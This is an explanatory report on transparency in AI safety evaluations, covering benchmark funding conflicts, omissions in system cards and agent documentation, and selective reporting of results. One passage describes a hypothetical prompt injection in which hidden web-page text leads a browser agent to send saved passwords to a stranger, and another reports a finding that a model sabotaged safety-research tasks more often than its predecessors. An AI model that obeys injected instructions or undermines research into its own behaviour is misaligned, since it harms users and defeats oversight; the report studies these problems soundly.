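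Later summaries have blurred the order of these disclosures. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that OpenAI's funding and its access to the problems both became public on the day o3 was announced. According to Epoch AI, it announced the partnership that day but did not explain OpenAI's ownership of the problems and access to them until January. A reader of the December paper would have learned that OpenAI had helped, but not that it had the solutions.

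### What OpenAI could have done with the answers

The obvious worry is that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu replied that the company had agreed not to, but only verbally. Other forum users urged him to get the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians answered that this wouldn't be very reassuring either, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Another user pointed out that a written agreement would at least increase the legal risk of breaking it.

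A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. If developers have the problems and answers, they can score each experimental version of a model and keep only the changes that raise the score. Other companies had to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model. No public evidence shows that OpenAI used FrontierMath this way. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

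That independent test depended on the holdout set, which Epoch AI's staff described inconsistently. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed and OpenAI had not seen it. At about the same time, Glazer wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it. The later statement confirmed this and added that OpenAI would see the problems but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that Glazer had promised a test on problems that OpenAI had never seen. His objection is reasonable, since a company with enough money could hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems.

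A holdout of 50 problems also has limited power. A model that can solve 25% of such problems could by chance score anywhere from about 13% to 37%, so only a large advantage from having seen the answers would stand out.

### Epoch AI's later disclosures

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to publish this information. It has since been much more open. Epoch AI's 2025 impact report states that OpenAI commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and that 20 of them are a private holdout set. This holdout set is a larger share of the problems than before but contains fewer of them, so the margin of error is wider. A model that can solve 25% of such problems could score from about 6% to 44% on a set of 20.

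Epoch AI also lists its collaborations on its website. The 2026 entries include auditing FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and evaluating an AI system on the same benchmark for Google DeepMind. Anyone who looks up a FrontierMath score can now find out that some companies on the leaderboard are also Epoch AI's clients. The list does not give amounts, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. That threshold is sensible for a large organisation, but a smaller sum could matter a great deal to an evaluator with two employees.

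Epoch AI's defence of the original deal deserves some weight. It approached several funders before it partnered with OpenAI, and hard problems by professional mathematicians are expensive. Without OpenAI's money, the benchmark might have been easier or might not have existed. But this argument only supports taking the money, and Epoch AI itself no longer defends having kept quiet about it.

### Companies that rank their own customers

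Some evaluators have a more permanent conflict than Epoch AI's, because they sell other services to the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and whose customers have included OpenAI and Cohere. Scale AI also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models using private questions and expert graders.

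Bansal and Maini worry that such a company could choose questions that favour its customers. They also describe how bias could arise without bad intent. The company may write similar questions for its training data and its tests, or the same experts may work on both and then prefer answers in the style they have taught.

To illustrate the second possibility, they ran a simulation with language models in place of human experts. They trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, then had GPT-4o and Claude each compare the two copies' answers to about 800 questions.

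| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

GPT-4o rated its own copy 7 Elo points ahead and Claude rated its own copy 81 points ahead, so the winner depended on which model was the judge. Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges were biased and calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude.

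The data do not support two separate estimates, because both come from the same 93-vote gap between the judges, divided by different totals. If the two copies were equally good, GPT-4o was fair and only Claude was biased, but Claude may have been fair and GPT-4o biased if the copy trained on Claude's answers was better. The experiment shows that judges can disagree in the direction of their own training data, but not how biased either judge was, and language models may not behave like human experts. Bansal and Maini also say they see no such effect in the actual SEAL rankings.

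In partial defence of private evaluators, private questions limit contamination, and expert graders may notice mistakes that volunteers would miss. Bansal and Maini accept both points. An evaluator with several rival customers can't favour each of them over the others, although it could favour them all over companies that buy nothing. If a leaderboard too obviously favoured the evaluator's customers, it would lose its value to them.

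Outsiders can't check any of this when the questions are private. Bansal and Maini therefore ask private evaluators to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their conflicts. They also suggest separating the staff who evaluate models from those who sell data, as financial firms do with conflicting divisions. The statement would be more useful to readers because they could compare a published customer list with the rankings, while they would have to take the internal separation on trust.

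Maini's affiliation shows how little readers can learn from a company's name on a title page. He lists DatologyAI, which curates training data for AI developers, alongside his university. The paper criticises companies in a related business but doesn't mention the connection. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but a sentence about the connection would have helped.

### Fuller statements from 2025 and 2026

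Most disclosures are short. Staufer and colleagues, for example, state in their 2025 paper that MATS, a research training programme, funded the work and paid stipends to two authors. This is adequate for a study that doesn't rank companies' products. Evaluators who rank products have more to explain, and two papers from 2026 show how to do it.

In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) present a benchmark of office tasks and use it to rank 11 AI systems from other companies. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with some of those companies. They disclose that Iterate.ai paid for the study, including $245.99 to run the models. They also state that they received no free credits, discounts or early access, and that they did not consult the companies beforehand or show them the results before publication.

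That last disclosure means the companies could not influence the findings, but also could not point out errors. Readers need to know whether companies had the chance to do either, and few papers make this clear.

Stenstrom and colleagues also left the products of their own company, Iterate.ai, out of the ranking, but they acknowledge that this doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Iterate.ai developed the tasks by testing its own systems, so the benchmark may suit some designs better than others. They also concede that readers can't verify results from private questions, even when the procedure is published. They disclose that they withheld the name of one company that hosts models because its terms of service forbid benchmarking.

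Messing's statement is mainly about his own interests, while theirs is mainly about the company's. MLCommons paid his salary while he analysed AILuminate, the safety benchmark it publishes. He owns shares in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, has worked for Facebook and Twitter, and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. His disclosures go back to a Google research award from 2010. The future job is probably the most important disclosure, because readers couldn't have learned of it from his affiliations or funding.

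Epoch AI's January 2025 statement discloses less than these but more than the single sentence in its December paper. It is clear about who owned the problems and who could see them, but doesn't give the size of the payment. All three longer statements contain claims specific enough that someone with inside knowledge could contradict them, whereas "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support" would have been true under almost any contract.

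Outsiders usually can't verify even a detailed conflict-of-interest statement. Staufer and colleagues note that other fields deal with this through formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits.

### Does funding change the results?

No study in AI appears to have compared the results of evaluators with financial ties to a developer to those of similar evaluators without such ties. The existing evidence is about related questions.

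Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report for the same models. The gap could reflect bias among developers or their knowledge of how to get the best out of their own models. The same research found that developers often use non-standard prompts. That extra elicitation would be desirable in a test of dangerous capabilities.

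Chatbot Arena provides stronger evidence that a developer's relationship with an evaluator can affect scores. On this site, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Messing cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that companies with closed models had received 61.4% of the site's data. Access to such data improved performance on the site's own kind of questions by up to 112%, with no matching gains on other benchmarks. The study also found that the site had let developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score, a form of selective reporting. The findings don't show that anyone paid for a better result.

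Medicine has much better evidence, which Bosten and Kleinberg summarise. A 2017 review found that studies supported by a drug company tended to favour that company's product. Another 2017 study found that clinical trials were more likely to report positive results when their lead researchers had financial ties to a company. In nutrition research, studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as studies with no industry funding to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion.

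These figures are a good reason to ask about funding in AI, but we can't infer from them whether funding biases results there, or by how much. Even in medicine, part of the pattern may arise because companies pay for trials of products they expect to succeed. Bias could be easier to catch in AI evaluations because another team can rerun a public benchmark on the same model within days, which is impossible with a drug trial. But it could also be harder to catch, because outsiders can't rerun a benchmark whose questions are private, and developers may replace the model before anyone else has tested it.

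Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing an evaluator's customers with other companies on two similar tests, one from that evaluator and one from an organisation with no ties to either group:

possible funding effect = (customers' average − others' average on the evaluator's test) − (customers' average − others' average on the unconnected test)

Suppose an evaluator's customers lead the other companies by eight points on its own test and by three points on an unconnected one. Better models could account for three points of the lead, which leaves five to explain. Some of those five could still reflect differences between the tests, so a convincing study would need many evaluators and models. Researchers would also need to know who the customers were. For Scale AI, Bansal and Maini relied on a screenshot that showed OpenAI and Cohere among its customers.

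## What do AI developers leave out of their own safety reports?

The largest AI developers publish long system cards with many test results, but they disclose much less about how they ran the tests, about social harms such as bias, and about the finished products that customers use. Several research groups have scored developers on these omissions. Some of their headline figures exaggerate the gaps because of how the researchers chose and compared documents, but the gaps are still large after allowing for this.

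### What developers published with 186 models

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what developers published when they released 186 models between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025. The 54 developers include companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies. They also examined 248 later sources, 211 of which come entirely from third parties.

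Of the seven social impacts the study covers, sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence, is closest to what safety evaluations usually test. The study doesn't cover tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so applying its findings to those tests is an inference.

Each release got a score from 0 to 3 on every topic: 0 if the developer published nothing, 1 for a vague mention of a test, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could also get 1 for technical details, such as the hardware used, that let readers estimate the cost. The averages below come from the paper's quarterly figures.

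| Topic | Releases with nothing on it | Average score, all 186 | Average score where the developer reported something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 (65%) | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Environmental costs | 109 (59%) | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Financial costs | 100 (54%) | 0.54 | 1.2 |
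| Data and moderation labour | 171 (92%) | 0.12 | 1.5 |

A developer that said it had not run an evaluation would also have scored zero, but Reuel and colleagues found no such statement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and kept the result private.

The scores seem fairly reliable. Pairs of annotators independently scored 20 of the releases, and their agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. The paper discloses that some of its authors had worked on models or evaluations it covers.

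### Why third parties scored higher

The study's best-known finding is that first-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison favours third-party evaluations. Every release got a score on all seven topics, including a zero wherever the developer had published nothing. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, and they kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper found in a search for bias evaluations would be very unlikely to score zero on bias. It also seems to have received no zeros for the topics it didn't cover, since the published counts contain no third-party scores for data and moderation labour.

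The 0.77 average can't cover only release reports, because the quarterly figures for those give an average of 0.56. It probably also includes 191 scores for evaluations that developers published after release. If so, those later evaluations averaged about 2.2, not far below the third-party average. As with the third-party papers, the study included them only because somebody had published an evaluation.

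Release reports average about 1.7 if we count only the topics on which the developer reported something. More than half of the gap between 0.56 and 2.64 therefore comes from topics on which developers reported nothing. The remaining gap of almost one point suggests that third parties describe their evaluations in more detail, though some of it is probably due to including only peer-reviewed papers.

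Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for country, type of organisation and year. Developers still scored lower on six topics. The paper claims this for all seven, but it had nothing to compare on labour. The regression uses the same lopsided sample, so it can't correct for how the sources came to be included.

Third-party evaluations cannot fill every gap in developers' reports. An outsider can test a released model for bias, but only the developer and its suppliers know how much electricity training used or what the data labellers earned.

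### Less detail over time

The average score on environmental costs fell from 1.7 for the 17 models released in 2022 to 0.2 for the 47 released in the first three quarters of 2025. The average score on bias fell less over the same period, from 0.9 to 0.6, but rose to 1.1 in the latest quarter.

Some of the decline may be due to new developers that never published much, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only mentioned bias vaguely with its most recent release. The researchers report similar patterns at Google and Anthropic.

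To find out why, they interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at companies. One company employee said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing.

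Other obstacles were practical. Emissions depend on where a data centre gets its electricity, and some computing suppliers won't tell their customers where the data centre is. Several interviewees also said good tests don't exist for some of the topics.

These explanations are plausible, but ten interviews can't establish how common each reason is. The researchers found the interviewees through their professional contacts and then by referral. The interview guide also had interviewers show charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation, which may have encouraged people to supply one.

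### Why the Transparency Index fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. They interpret this as a reversal of earlier progress, but the index changed a great deal between the two editions.

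| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58 | 40.69 |
| Companies scored | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own report for the index | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 altered, 55 new |

Some of the altered indicators are harder to satisfy. In 2024, a company earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts.

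The way the team gathered information also matters. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2024 released new information in them on an average of 16.6 indicators, but for six of the 13 companies in 2025, the researchers had to rely on what was already public. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney were also new to the index, and the last two shared the lowest score, 14.

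New companies can't account for the whole fall in scores. The paper lists six companies whose scores dropped from one edition to the next, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). But 91 indicators were new or altered, so a company could publish the same information as before and still lose points. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

The changed indicators therefore almost certainly explain part of the fall, but the published averages don't show how much. Some companies have clearly become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but it stopped in 2025. Cases like this are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point drop.

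A company's total score is also a poor guide to its safety reporting. Only ten of the 100 indicators cover risk testing and the model's safeguards, while 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build it. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish their risk evaluation results but often omit what outsiders would need to repeat the evaluations. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its test data overlapped with its training data. This is consistent with the contamination audit described earlier, in which system cards disclosed the least.

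Some disclosures that look missing are just hard to find, especially for someone who reads only the system card. For the six companies that did not write a report, the researchers also had an AI agent search for the same information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on eight. After companies saw their draft scores and responded, the scores rose by an average of 9.7 points.

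The paper discloses that Kevin Klyman, one of its authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, and states that the scores were final by then. But according to its timeline, the team finalised scores from September to December. Google lost six points, so there is no sign that it benefited.

### Agents without their own system cards

A company that builds an AI agent often uses another developer's model and adds its own tools, memory and instructions. The agent may have no system card even when the model has a detailed one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents. Leon Staufer, who also led the work on Audit Cards, led the project. His team used public information up to the end of 2025 and corresponded with the developers. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (University of Cambridge, February 2026) gives counts from the index.

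| Information published | Agents |
|---|---|
| System card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 of 30 |
| Data from third-party tests | 7 of 30 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 of 30 |
| Any safety evaluation of the agent, among the 13 most autonomous | 4 of 13 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Those companies already have teams that test models and write system cards, which may be why these agents have cards of their own.

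Outside China, almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent without its own card may still run on a model that has been tested. But the model's results may not carry over to the agent. Staufer argues that an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies produce important safety behaviour, as well as the model. Changing the harness can also change a safety score, as we saw earlier.

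Suppose a company builds a browser agent that can read web pages and use saved passwords. A malicious page might contain hidden text telling the agent to send those passwords to a stranger. Security researchers have already shown that malicious web pages could hijack a browser agent and make it carry out commands. The model's developer may report in the system card how often the model obeyed hidden instructions in the developer's own tests. But the card won't cover whether this browser shows the model both the page and the passwords, or whether it asks the user before sending anything.

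Staufer's team found no information for 64% of the index's safety-related fields on browser agents, compared with 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. Across all 1,350 fields, which also cover technical and legal information, only 198 (15%) were empty. Developers evidently document safety much less than other subjects.

These figures cover prominent products from developers worth more than a billion dollars, so they aren't evidence about smaller companies. They are also more than nine months old, and developers may have published more since then.

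### Results with and without safeguards

A developer that tests the right product can still mislead readers by reporting results for only one of its set-ups. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should test dangerous capabilities both with and without safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering out harmful answers.

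Suppose two models each give useful help with 2% of requests about chemical weapons when safeguards are on. With safeguards off, the first helps with 60% of them and the second still helps with 2%. A system card that reports only the results with safeguards on would make the models look equally safe.

The first model has dangerous knowledge, and anyone who gets around its safeguards can use that knowledge. The second has too little of it to be much help. Its safeguards may not work at all, but nobody would notice until the developer put them on a more capable model.

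If a developer instead reported only the results from tests without safeguards, readers would know that the first model can help with 60% of the requests, but not that ordinary users almost never get that help.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the argument with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge by asking chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would not refuse them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, and measured how often each model complied.

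| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored the same on knowledge, and o1, Claude and Gemini had similar compliance rates. GPT-4o combined the most knowledge with the weakest refusals, which neither measurement shows on its own. All four models are now obsolete. The scores are also rough guides at best, because a model that answers test questions correctly may be no help with a real weapon, and a model that complies may give a wrong answer.

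At the time, developers varied widely in whether they reported safety results with safeguards, without them, or both. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and had not reported results with safeguards. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation for R1.

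DeepSeek's omission was especially serious because R1's weights are public. Anyone with a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing, so results from tests without safeguards are a better guide to what a determined user could do with it. Publishing those results need not be dangerous, because a developer can disclose a score, or just whether the model crossed a danger threshold, without the answers.

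More recent cards, such as Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describe the set-ups more clearly, but readers still have to check which version produced each number.

### Bad news below a good headline

A system card can also include an important result and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked for this in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of those models, and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the findings.

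Simula's researchers did not test the models. When they published the summary, Anthropic had already shut down both models for all users because of a US export-control directive. Outsiders therefore had little besides the card to rely on.

According to Simula, outsiders could not have reproduced several of the strongest benchmark results even with access, because the results depended on Anthropic's internal harnesses, very large computing budgets, or settings that the company doesn't offer to the public. Simula found similar practices in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about contamination and how its models compare with competitors'.

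It also criticises Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. A company can disclose less than it used to and still disclose more than its competitors, so comparing it only with them would miss the reduction.

Simula's most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed declines in Mythos 5's safety results quietly, under a reassuring headline. The card includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling the risk of self-harm. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

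Whether a headline is too reassuring is partly a matter of judgment. Simula's own summary isn't ideal either, because it gives the sevenfold increase without the rates. An increase from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 5% to 35%. Still, the complaint exposes a weakness in disclosure audits. An auditor who checked only whether the card reported the result would give it full marks, even if few readers found it.

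Simula also objects to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying the user. Anthropic might have a good reason for secrecy, since a user who knew the safeguard was active could try to get around it. But an outside researcher using the public version could unknowingly test the weakened model and publish a score that was too low. Anthropic could avoid this by telling trusted testers when the safeguard is active.

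### Grades from an advocacy group

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, including how they test for danger. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect system cards published since then.

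The most relevant grade is for "risk assessment", which covers tests of dangerous capabilities, elicitation, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, independent review, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai failed.

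The index also praises Anthropic for publishing its system prompts, and describes the company's tests for misaligned behaviour and autonomous research as solid, with strong elicitation. It credits OpenAI with strong external testing and regular reports on malicious uses the company has disrupted. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

The praise for elicitation is consistent with the finding by Angulo and colleagues that no system card fully reported it. They audited one capability score per card, while the experts judged each company's testing as a whole. A company can put a lot of effort into elicitation and still describe it poorly when reporting a particular score.

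The grades are harder to check than the counts in the other studies. Each expert could weight the indicators differently, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The overall grades also reflect policy positions, such as whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Two of the experts founded advocacy organisations of their own. The risk-assessment grade is more useful than the overall grade for judging evaluations, since none of its six indicators measures a company's policy positions.

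The table below compares eight developers on three of these measures. The Transparency Index groups come from Wan and colleagues. The middle group averaged 36 points and the lowest group averaged 15.

| Developer | Detail on social impacts, 0 to 3 (releases up to 2025) | Transparency Index, 2025 | Risk-assessment grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | Middle | C+ |
| Meta | 1.18 | Middle | D+ |
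| DeepSeek | 0.77 | Middle | F |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | Middle | C+ |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | Middle | C+ |
| Alibaba | 0.33 | Middle | F |
| Mistral | 0.32 | Lowest | F |
| xAI | 0.00 | Lowest | D− |

Mistral and xAI do badly on all three measures, so their low standing doesn't depend on one group's choice of questions. The measures aren't fully independent, because Klyman worked on both the Transparency Index and the social-impact study. But the Future of Life Institute's separate panel also rated both companies poorly.

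The order of the other six depends heavily on the topic. Much of Meta's 1.18 comes from environmental reporting, on which it averaged 2.75. DeepSeek scored slightly higher than OpenAI on social impacts, and its best topic was financial costs. Scores on these topics don't show whether a company tested its models for help with weapons, and the institute's panel gave DeepSeek an F on that kind of testing.

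## How much should missing information lower trust in a safety result?

A missing detail should lower trust in a safety result by about as much as that detail could change the conclusion. It should lower trust further if the publisher probably left it out because it was unflattering. Readers may still trust a result more than it deserves, because a publisher can raise their trust without improving the test.

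### What disclosure does to readers' trust

No one appears to have run an experiment on how disclosure affects trust in a safety evaluation. The closest studies are about AI companies, warning labels and scientific papers, so applying their findings to safety evaluations is an inference.

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade short descriptions of imaginary AI companies. The descriptions varied in five respects, including how much the company explained about its technology and how many kinds of environment the technology could handle. A company with the worst description in every respect got an estimated grade of about 2.9. Full explanations added 1.8 to the grade, and partial explanations 0.9. Technology that could handle a variety of complex environments, rather than only standard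 ones, added just 0.14.

The participants never saw any explanations. They gave the extra credit because they read that the company provided them. If readers of system cards react the same way, a developer could gain trust by publishing a long document that nobody checks.

People say they want disclosure. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults, 89% of whom supported making AI companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. *Credibility of preprints* cites a Pew survey in which most US adults said they trust scientific findings more if the data are public. But when the Verasight poll asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to determine if a model is safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

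What people say they value may not affect their judgment of a particular result. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 209 academics trusted results more when they came from preregistered studies, in which researchers publish their plans in advance. The evidence was too ambiguous to show whether they did.

Disclosure can also make people trust the discloser less. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research on people and organisations that admit to using AI, including a set of 13 experiments in which the admission consistently reduced trust in them. An evaluator who reports using an LLM judge might likewise be trusted less, while one who used the same judge and did not report it would avoid this.

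Warnings also don't necessarily change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Two explicit warnings each lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations, but had little effect on its influence over participants. A caveat in a system card could likewise make readers a little warier without changing their decisions.

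Specialists may be harder to sway. The 19 researchers, engineers and policy workers interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) did not think benchmark scores were enough for choosing a model, and relied on their own tests or other kinds of evaluation. Still, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports an experiment on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which adding detailed model cards led to a moderate rise in downloads. Better documentation doesn't make a model safer, so downloads don't show whether its results deserve trust.

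### Hidden errors in a safety audit

Some missing details can reverse a conclusion. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, demonstrate this with their own mistakes. They set out to check five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and watching the scores. On most such tests, changing the attribute under test should change the score, while changing only the wording or layout should not. They tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each benchmark, and calculated a ratio for each of the ten combinations:

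selectivity = average score change after edits to the attribute under test / the larger of the average changes after edits to wording and to layout

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the score responds more to substance than to presentation. The denominator has a minimum value of 0.01 to avoid division by zero.

They ran into five kinds of failure, none of which a reader could have spotted in the final numbers.

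| Failure | What went wrong | How it would have misled a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that had no effect | The code that relabelled answer options changed a field that the scoring program ignored, so on TruthfulQA and BBQ the models saw the original labels every time | The models would have looked less sensitive to layout than anyone had shown |
| Unreadable answers | A program could interpret only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong | Changes in the score would have reflected the program's limits |
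| Wrong scoring rule | On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, the software treated the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer | Mistral's score of 0.99 would have looked like excellent fairness |
| Wrong margin of error | The analysis resampled original and edited questions separately, although they come in pairs | The uncertainty would have been the wrong size |
| Unsuitable ratio | On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the person's group changes | A ratio of zero could have meant a fair model or a broken test |

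The wrong scoring rule matters most for safety claims, because Mistral's score of 0.99 meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype. A document that reported the model, benchmark and score correctly but left out the scoring rule could lead readers to conclude the opposite, and they could not detect the mistake from the document.

Li and colleagues introduced another error while fixing the first. On ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise hateful text, their new program looked for two target words among the model's 50 most probable next words. Usually neither was there, so the program used a default answer. As a result, the score never changed when they edited wording or layout, but a quirk of the labels made it change by 0.2 when they edited the attribute. With the minimum denominator of 0.01, the formula gives a ratio of 20, which looks like strong support for the benchmark.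 They noticed the problem only when they looked at the raw outputs.

Li and colleagues then proposed six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of the ten combinations could have passed all six, because two of the checks had not been implemented. Three combinations were unsuitable for the method, three used unvalidated scoring programs, and two failed an implemented check. One of the failures had a ratio of about 85 because its denominator was only 0.012. The remaining two combinations, both on TruthfulQA, passed every implemented check.

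The zero is therefore not evidence against the five benchmarks, and a case study of one team's code can't show how common such errors are. But seven bugs or misreadings in one small project suggest that a plausible number deserves limited trust until someone has inspected the outputs behind it. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every error they find, with the misleading number each error produced and the corrected one. Such a log might make a careful team look careless, which is a good reason for readers not to count admitted errors against a team that fixed them.

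### Publishing the best of many runs

The number of runs behind a published result can also change what it means. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 10%, and a developer measures it with 500 prompts. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is:

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points

A single run could easily give 9% or 11%. If the developer does ten independent runs and publishes only the lowest rate, the average result is about 1.54 standard errors below the truth:

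10% − (1.54 × 1.34) ≈ 7.9%

| Independent runs | Average of the lowest rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.2% |
| 5 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 7.0% |

Even when every run is a fair test and nobody has falsified anything, an ordinary margin of error can mislead a reader who sees only the lowest of ten results. About one time in three, the 95% interval around that result would lie entirely below the true rate.

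These figures assume each run uses new prompts or the model's answers vary at random. If a model fails the same 50 prompts every time, every run gives 10% and there is no lower result to select. But testers can change the harness, the grader's instructions or the model version between runs, which spreads the results out further. If such changes added a standard deviation of three points, the lowest of ten results would average about 4.9%.

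A developer can have a good reason to run a test several times and report one score. If a model is tested ten times for a dangerous skill, the highest score may be the best guide to what a determined user could achieve, and publishing the lowest would understate the danger. Readers need to know how many runs there were and which one the developer reported.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents a large-scale version of this practice on Chatbot Arena, the voting site described earlier. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The site ranks models by user preference and doesn't test safety, so any lesson for safety evaluations is an inference.

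To see how much luck could change a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less reliable on how much a developer gains by testing many variants. One passage describes a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, while another gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers picked arbitrarily. It estimates that a developer that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

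LMArena also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, since each is about 20 points either way. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the scores of identical models can differ only by chance, and a developer exploits that chance by publishing its best score.

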